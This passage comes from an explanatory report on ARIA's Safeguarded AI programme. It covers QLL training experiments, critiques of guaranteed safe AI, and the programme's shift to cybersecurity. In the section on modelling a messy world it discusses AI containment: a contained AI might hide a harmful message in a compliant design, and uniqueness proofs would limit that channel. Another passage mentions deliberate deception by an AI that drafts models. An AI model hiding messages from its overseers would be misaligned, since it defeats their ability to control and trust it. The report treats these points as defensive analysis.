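If 99 of 100 images have a truth value of 1 and the other has a value of 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.99, which barely reflects the bad image. The soft "for all" is 0.50 at p = −1 and about 0.016 at p = −10. As p goes to −∞, it approaches 0.01, the value of the worst image. As with "and", a softer setting would let an optimiser learn from all the images, while a harder one would be closer to the real requirement.

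Capucci uses means because sums depend too much on the number of values. A thousand nearly false values of 0.01 add up to 10, which would make "there exists" seem very true, while their mean is still 0.01. Over a continuous range, the mean becomes an integral, and the limiting "for all" ignores exceptions that have zero probability. This should be harmless for a continuous network, because if the network clearly violates a requirement at one input, it also violates it at nearby inputs, which together have positive probability.

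So far this gives a way to calculate values but no rules for proving things about them. Capucci tried two ways of giving the quantifiers a categorical semantics, and both failed because the general theory he was using reintroduced idempotence. In December 2025, in the abstract of a talk called *A Second Taste of Quantitative Logic*, he promised to sketch a new construction. In *Quantifiers for Quantitative Logics in Coq*, Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues describe a project to formalise such quantifiers, and say it is uncertain how to give them a semantics that keeps strong guarantees. That team, which includes Capucci, has since published an extended abstract, *Quantifiers for differentiable logics in Rocq*. Capucci and colleagues still list quantifiers as the next step for QLL.

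### Training networks with QLL

Flinkow and colleagues tested whether QLL produces networks that pass verification. They used two standard sets of 70,000 small images each, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothes, shoes and bags), and made a third from 340 photographs of dice. They compared QLL with DL2, the STL metric, four fuzzy logics and a baseline trained only to predict, but did not test every alternative on every task.

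The networks were tiny, with two convolutional layers of 4 and 8 channels followed by two fully connected layers. For each configuration, the team trained five networks from different random starting points, each for 100 passes through the data. They did not tune the settings separately for each logic. They then attacked the networks with AutoPGD, a stronger version of projected gradient descent, and ran Marabou through Vehicle on a random subset of the test images, with a limit of 30 seconds per case. Verification took almost nine days on one machine, more than twice as long as training.

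The table gives the percentage of cases that Marabou verified, with the standard deviation across the five runs. Where the team tried several hardness settings, it shows the best one for each logic.

| Requirement | QLL | DL2 | STL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct class scores highest, MNIST | 46.0 ± 23.2 | 10.4 ± 21.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct class scores highest, Fashion-MNIST | 23.2 ± 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
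| No confusion between clothing and footwear | 97.4 ± 2.7 | 31.0 ± 19.0 | 28.4 ± 16.9 | 19.0 ± 0.0 |
| Correct class scores above a threshold, MNIST | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 24.2 ± 10.3 | 93.4 ± 9.4 | 2.0 ± 1.9 |
| Never predict two opposite faces of a die | 82.9 ± 7.2 | 13.5 ± 16.2 | 82.4 ± 18.9 | 12.4 ± 12.1 |
| Predict exactly one of each opposite pair | 14.7 ± 10.3 | 3.2 ± 3.0 | 10.6 ± 9.1 | 6.2 ± 6.2 |

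The clothing result is the most convincing. QLL's lead over DL2 is almost eight times its standard error. QLL's 97.4% comes from the softest setting, p = 1, but the other three settings also gave between 87% and 90%. Timeouts cannot explain the gap. At p = 5, QLL verified 87.2% of cases, while DL2 would reach only 67.6% even if the property held in every case Marabou left undecided.

The MNIST robustness result is less certain. The networks had to keep the correct digit's score highest when every pixel could change by up to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. QLL leads by about 2.5 standard errors, which is reasonable but not overwhelming evidence from five runs. DL2's mean of 10.4 and standard deviation of 21.6 suggest that one of its networks did well and the others had almost no verified cases. Marabou also left 30% of the QLL cases undecided. When the team checked the same networks against changes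 half as large, QLL's figure rose to 88.2 ± 2.7%, compared with 38.6 ± 40.9% for DL2, so the advantage is probably real.

QLL and STL were practically level on two requirements, although Flinkow and colleagues claim substantially higher verification rates for QLL on every constraint. On the opposite-faces requirement, STL was slightly ahead at p = 5. On the threshold requirement, the two tied exactly because it is a single comparison with no "and" or "or", so both logics produce the same loss. Their large lead over DL2 on that requirement must come from the scale of values. DL2's loss is flat at zero once a requirement holds, so an attack has no gradient to follow towards nearby violations, whereas QLL and STL continue into negative numbers.

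Flat losses also made some attacks overstate how robust the networks were. On MNIST, networks trained with fuzzy logics withstood attacks on 92% to 95% of images when the same fuzzy logic guided the attack. When QLL guided the attack instead, they withstood it on at most 0.3% of images. Marabou verified none of the cases it was run on.

The gains came with some loss of accuracy. On MNIST, robustness training with QLL reduced the share of correct predictions from 97.6% to 96.1%. On the clothing task, it fell from 87.4% to 84.4% at the setting with the best verification rate. The gains look worth this loss for a safety-critical component, but the tasks are too small to show how much accuracy would fall elsewhere. The dice test set has only 68 images, and Flinkow and colleagues call the experiments "purely demonstrative".

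It is also unclear which feature of QLL is responsible. Shadow-lifting alone is not enough, since STL and one of the fuzzy logics have it and still scored 0% on MNIST robustness. The experiments could not separate the effect of the scale from that of the soft connectives. Flinkow and colleagues consider the lack of an adequate explanation their biggest limitation. They have no theorem guaranteeing that a network with a low enough loss meets the requirement across the whole permitted range, and they expect a proof to require the quantifiers that QLL still lacks. Without such a theorem, every trained network has to go through the slow verifier.

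## Outside judgements and the programme's change of course

People disagree about whether proofs like the one about the car in the crosswind can make powerful AI safe. Most of the published criticism concerns the formal approach in general rather than TA1.1, and none of the critics below mentions the Strathclyde-led project. Much of their criticism dates from 2024 and early 2025, before the papers on quantitative linear logic (QLL) came out.

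### The case for guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) gave the approach its name. The term covers any method that combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The paper's 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Like the 2024 plan, the paper starts from the limits of testing. A proof covers every situation that its world model allows, and outsiders can inspect the model.

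Nora Ammann, another co-author, defended the approach in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argued that proofs would help parties who distrust each other, because a regulator or a rival company could check a certificate without trusting whoever produced it. They might need to see commercially sensitive data before they could rely on red-teaming results. She added that developers could reuse a world model for later AI systems, which would spread the cost of building it.

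Ammann thinks the approach deserves serious investment as a way of using AI systems that are too dangerous to interact with directly but not too capable to contain. She does not claim that it will certainly work or that it deals with every risk from AI. The supporters are not independent of ARIA's programme. Dalrymple founded it, Ammann now runs it, and their co-author Alessandro Abate leads a TA1.1 project at Oxford.

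### Modelling a messy world

Andrew Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols, and that nobody has a complete symbolic description of the physical world. His example in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs would not make the landing software fail. But about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, perfect software would cut the chance of failure from 50% to 40%.

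Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson thinks that predicting precisely how a new virus affects people would require simulating a whole human body for years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. Proving that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone would be harder still, because the modeller cannot know who will read it.

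Ammann replies that a model can be vague as long as it is not wrong. For example, it may be enough to know that a temperature stays below some limit. Researchers call such a model a sound overapproximation, which allows everything that can happen and possibly some things that cannot. To screen a virus, she would compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the virus if any pair could let it enter a cell. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

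Her reply shows that a safety proof needs less precision than Dickson asks for, but not that the model includes every route to harm. For example, her test would miss DNA inserted directly into a human cell with the gene-editing tool CRISPR, a route Dickson mentions.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes the same complaint more generally. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), he says that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody then has to show that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time studying the threats directly. He later called the agenda "vaporware" in a comment under Ammann's post. He also accused its advocates of citing closed, well-understood domains when asked whether it is feasible, and the dangers of near-future AI when asked why it matters.

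Ammann's account of where the approach works partly supports him. She recommends it for electricity grids and supply chains but not for chatbots, because natural language is too open. She also thinks it is less suitable where the outcome depends on what particular individuals do. Yet some of the AI systems she worries about are dangerous because they could manipulate people. She would therefore keep such a system contained and use it only for engineering tasks whose results a verifier can check.

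Even then, the AI might hide a harmful message in a design that meets the specification. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the design is the only correct solution. The AI could then only submit that design or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information. Most engineering problems have many acceptable solutions, so this rule would exclude a lot of useful work. She allows a looser version that limits how much information the AI's choice of solution can carry.

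### Defining harm

A good world model is of little use if nobody can specify what counts as harm. A commenter on Dickson's post argues that it is possible to prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but far harder to prove that it never sends a series of ordinary requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database. The specification would have to cover every way the program could damage any system it might reach.

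Ammann would list the states that a particular system must not enter, rather than define harm in general. She also describes a design in which an advanced controller runs the system only while a simpler backup could still bring it back to safety. This makes the check easier because the verifier has to look only a few steps ahead. For the grid battery, engineers might require the advanced controller to leave enough charge for the backup to handle a sudden rise in demand.

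This works well when engineers know which states are dangerous, as with the edge of the road in the crosswind example, but it does not solve the database problem, where the danger lies in a system the modellers have never seen.

Dickson's claim that supporters promise a failure rate of zero is weaker. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, answered that a specification can allow a small probability of harm, and the 2024 plan did allow one.

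Dickson also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof. Ammann's answer is to combine cryptographic authentication with tamper-resistant hardware. Vehicle already does a small part of this by storing a hash of the network file, although the hash does not cover the chip that runs the network. In ARIA's 2026 thesis, Ammann still lists the problem as needing further research.

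### Large networks

Hatfield-Dodds considers the weights of modern AI models "completely intractable to reason about". Even a small language model has a few billion weights, far more than formal tools can usefully handle. He adds that proofs often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact, which can make their conclusions irrelevant.

Ammann largely agrees about the weights but says the approach does not depend on verifying them. The verifier checks what the AI proposes, however the AI arrived at it. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the 2024 position paper, gives the same answer.

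That answer works better for the programme than for the Strathclyde-led project, which aims to verify networks themselves. In the project's experiments, verification took almost nine days even though the networks were tiny. This doesn't necessarily rule the method out, because a controller for a battery or a car can be much smaller than a language model. But in its call, ARIA asked for a language that could handle networks of 100 million parameters, far larger than those in the experiments.

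According to ARIA's 2026 thesis, finding a direct proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable may be intractable. Ammann proposes training another network to act as a certificate of stability, such as a Lyapunov function, and then checking that certificate, which should take much less computation than finding it.

### From abstract mathematics to use

Applied category theorists have had trouble persuading other scientists to use their work. Wolchover (2026) found in *Can the Most Abstract Math Make the World a Better Place?* that they have not gained acceptance in climate science. Climate models already work well enough for their users, and rebuilding them would take a lot of effort. Amar Hadzihasanovic, who leads a TA1.1 project in Tallinn, told her that modellers respond to his advice by asking how long it would take.

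The approach is further along in epidemiology, where John Baez and his collaborators built StockFlow, a program that lets specialists model different aspects of an outbreak and join the models together. Epidemiologists have not widely adopted it, although one of its developers, Nate Osgood, teaches it to his students. Wolchover began as a sceptic and came to think it plausible that the approach could help with complicated real systems. Her article is the closest thing to an outside judgement of TA1.1, but she does not assess any of TA1.1's theorems.

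Other mathematicians have commented mainly on the funder and the purpose of the work. *Category Theorists in AI* (Baez, 2025) lists nine of the programme's category theory projects, but not the Strathclyde-led one. Baez was glad that Britain was funding AI safety, but doubted that safety work would keep up with the race to build more powerful AI. In the comments, Tom Leinster of Edinburgh said he was suspicious of ARIA because of its management jargon and apparent links to the military and intelligence world. David Corfield, who has a TA1.1 grant, replied that he had seen no reason for suspicion.

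Baez also worries about how people will use the mathematics. His work on composing systems, which his team uses for epidemiology, helped inspire the double operadic theory that ARIA is now funding. Capucci accepts that such abstract theory could also serve harmful purposes, but expects it to do more good than harm.

### The change of course

ARIA has revised its plans more than once. In November 2025 it cancelled the machine-learning strand, which would have given a non-profit organisation £18 million to develop AI for the programme. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, so general-purpose models would probably soon do much of what the organisation's specialised AI was meant to do. Applications were about to close, and he thought ARIA would more likely than not have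 rejected them all. ARIA put the money into TA1's tools instead.

ARIA then dropped the second phase of the programme's applications strand, which was to use AI in physical systems such as energy networks. Nine teams were working on the first phase, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). ARIA let them finish and considered extending a few of their projects.

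The applications were supposed to show that people could benefit from powerful AI without open access to it. This would have mattered most if developers kept their riskiest models off the open market. ARIA concluded that the rapid advance of frontier AI had disproved the hypothesis that they might.

In the May 2026 thesis, Ammann also gave a political reason for changing course. The original programme had aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers, but she judged that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. The programme would instead try to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

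Ammann had recently taken over as programme director, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (30 April 2026). Dalrymple had led the programme for almost three years and became its technical adviser. Ammann's profile at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes her as the current director.

ARIA changed course because AI advanced quickly and governments did not agree on gatekeepers. None of this shows that the mathematics failed. But ARIA gave up the experiments that could best have settled the argument between Dickson and Ammann, by showing whether a team could obtain a useful guarantee about a physical system that people depend on. When Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda vaporware, another commenter replied that ARIA's projects would test it. The remaining physical projects are a weaker test. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who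 work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. ARIA has so far reported no safety guarantee from this work.

### Cybersecurity and the theory strand

When the director changed, ARIA announced that TA1 contracts, funding and objectives would stay the same. But the intended use of the theory changed a great deal. It was originally meant to describe the world models a gatekeeper would rely on. ARIA now wants an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to write and verify software, hardware designs and scientific models.

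Dalrymple also hopes that leading AI companies will use the toolkit to train their models. A proof checker is hard to cheat because a proof must cover every case, whereas a model can learn to pass a limited set of tests. Better training would make AI more useful for verification but could also make it more capable in general, so Baez's concern about side effects applies more directly to the new plan than to the old one.

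ARIA published its cybersecurity call on 20 May 2026 and has since chosen eight projects, which share £22 million, an average of £2.75 million each. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's notice, each team could receive up to £3.5 million, as much as ARIA originally offered the whole theory strand for its first year. The projects range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks each system they verify. In December 2026 ARIA was still accepting proposals.

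HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, is a good precedent for this work. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a helicopter. Critics of guaranteed safe AI have fewer objections to verifying software, because software is itself a system of symbols. Dickson recommends verifying more software. Hatfield-Dodds is also broadly in favour, but doesn't regard verified software as a substitute for work on AI safety.

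The cybersecurity projects will not reveal much about TA1.1, though. HACMS succeeded without the new theory, and in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026) ARIA encouraged applicants to "take whatever AI and tooling you can get your hands on". If the projects succeed, they will show that AI can help secure important software, but not that double categories or QLL were needed. Those theories would be more useful for physical systems, which involve continuous change, uncertain probabilities and trained controllers. ARIA plans to return to such systems as its tools mature, but the programme ends in late 2027 and Ammann has not decided whether to issue another call for applications.

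### What AI-written proofs change

Proofs about large programs used to take too much human labour to be practical. Recent AI progress has weakened this objection more than any other. In early 2025 Ammann could cite only miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems on which AI's success rate had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By May 2026 ARIA's thesis cited a November 2025 *Nature* paper by Hubert and colleagues on formal reasoning at the level of mathematical olympiads.

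The thesis also cites a case in which the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, a job estimated to take human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. Ammann uses such cases to argue that AI now writes software faster than people can verify it. She expects AI to reduce the effort that proofs take as well, and the cybersecurity projects will test whether it can do so for software in real use.

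Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He expected modelling and specification to remain the hard part, and thought AI would not help much with them until it was far more capable than human experts. Success at olympiad problems does not test this prediction, because each problem comes with an exact statement of what to prove. Engineers have no comparable statement of what it means for a power grid to be safe.

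AI may also become good at writing models. Ammann has proposed assistants that draft parts of a model and search for surprising consequences, much as coding assistants help programmers. She does not want to automate the task fully, because people might miss an AI's mistakes or deliberate deception. In the 2026 thesis, she expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust will depend more on the specifications and assumptions behind them. She and Dickson therefore largely agree about where the difficulty lies, but she is more optimistic about overcoming it.

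If AI makes proofs easy to produce, some of TA1.1's theory could become less valuable. For example, Capucci and Myers's method of combining Lyapunov functions saves work that AI agents may soon do easily. However, a language that helps people read and audit a large model would become more important. QLL would also remain useful, since people would still need to train networks that meet their specifications.
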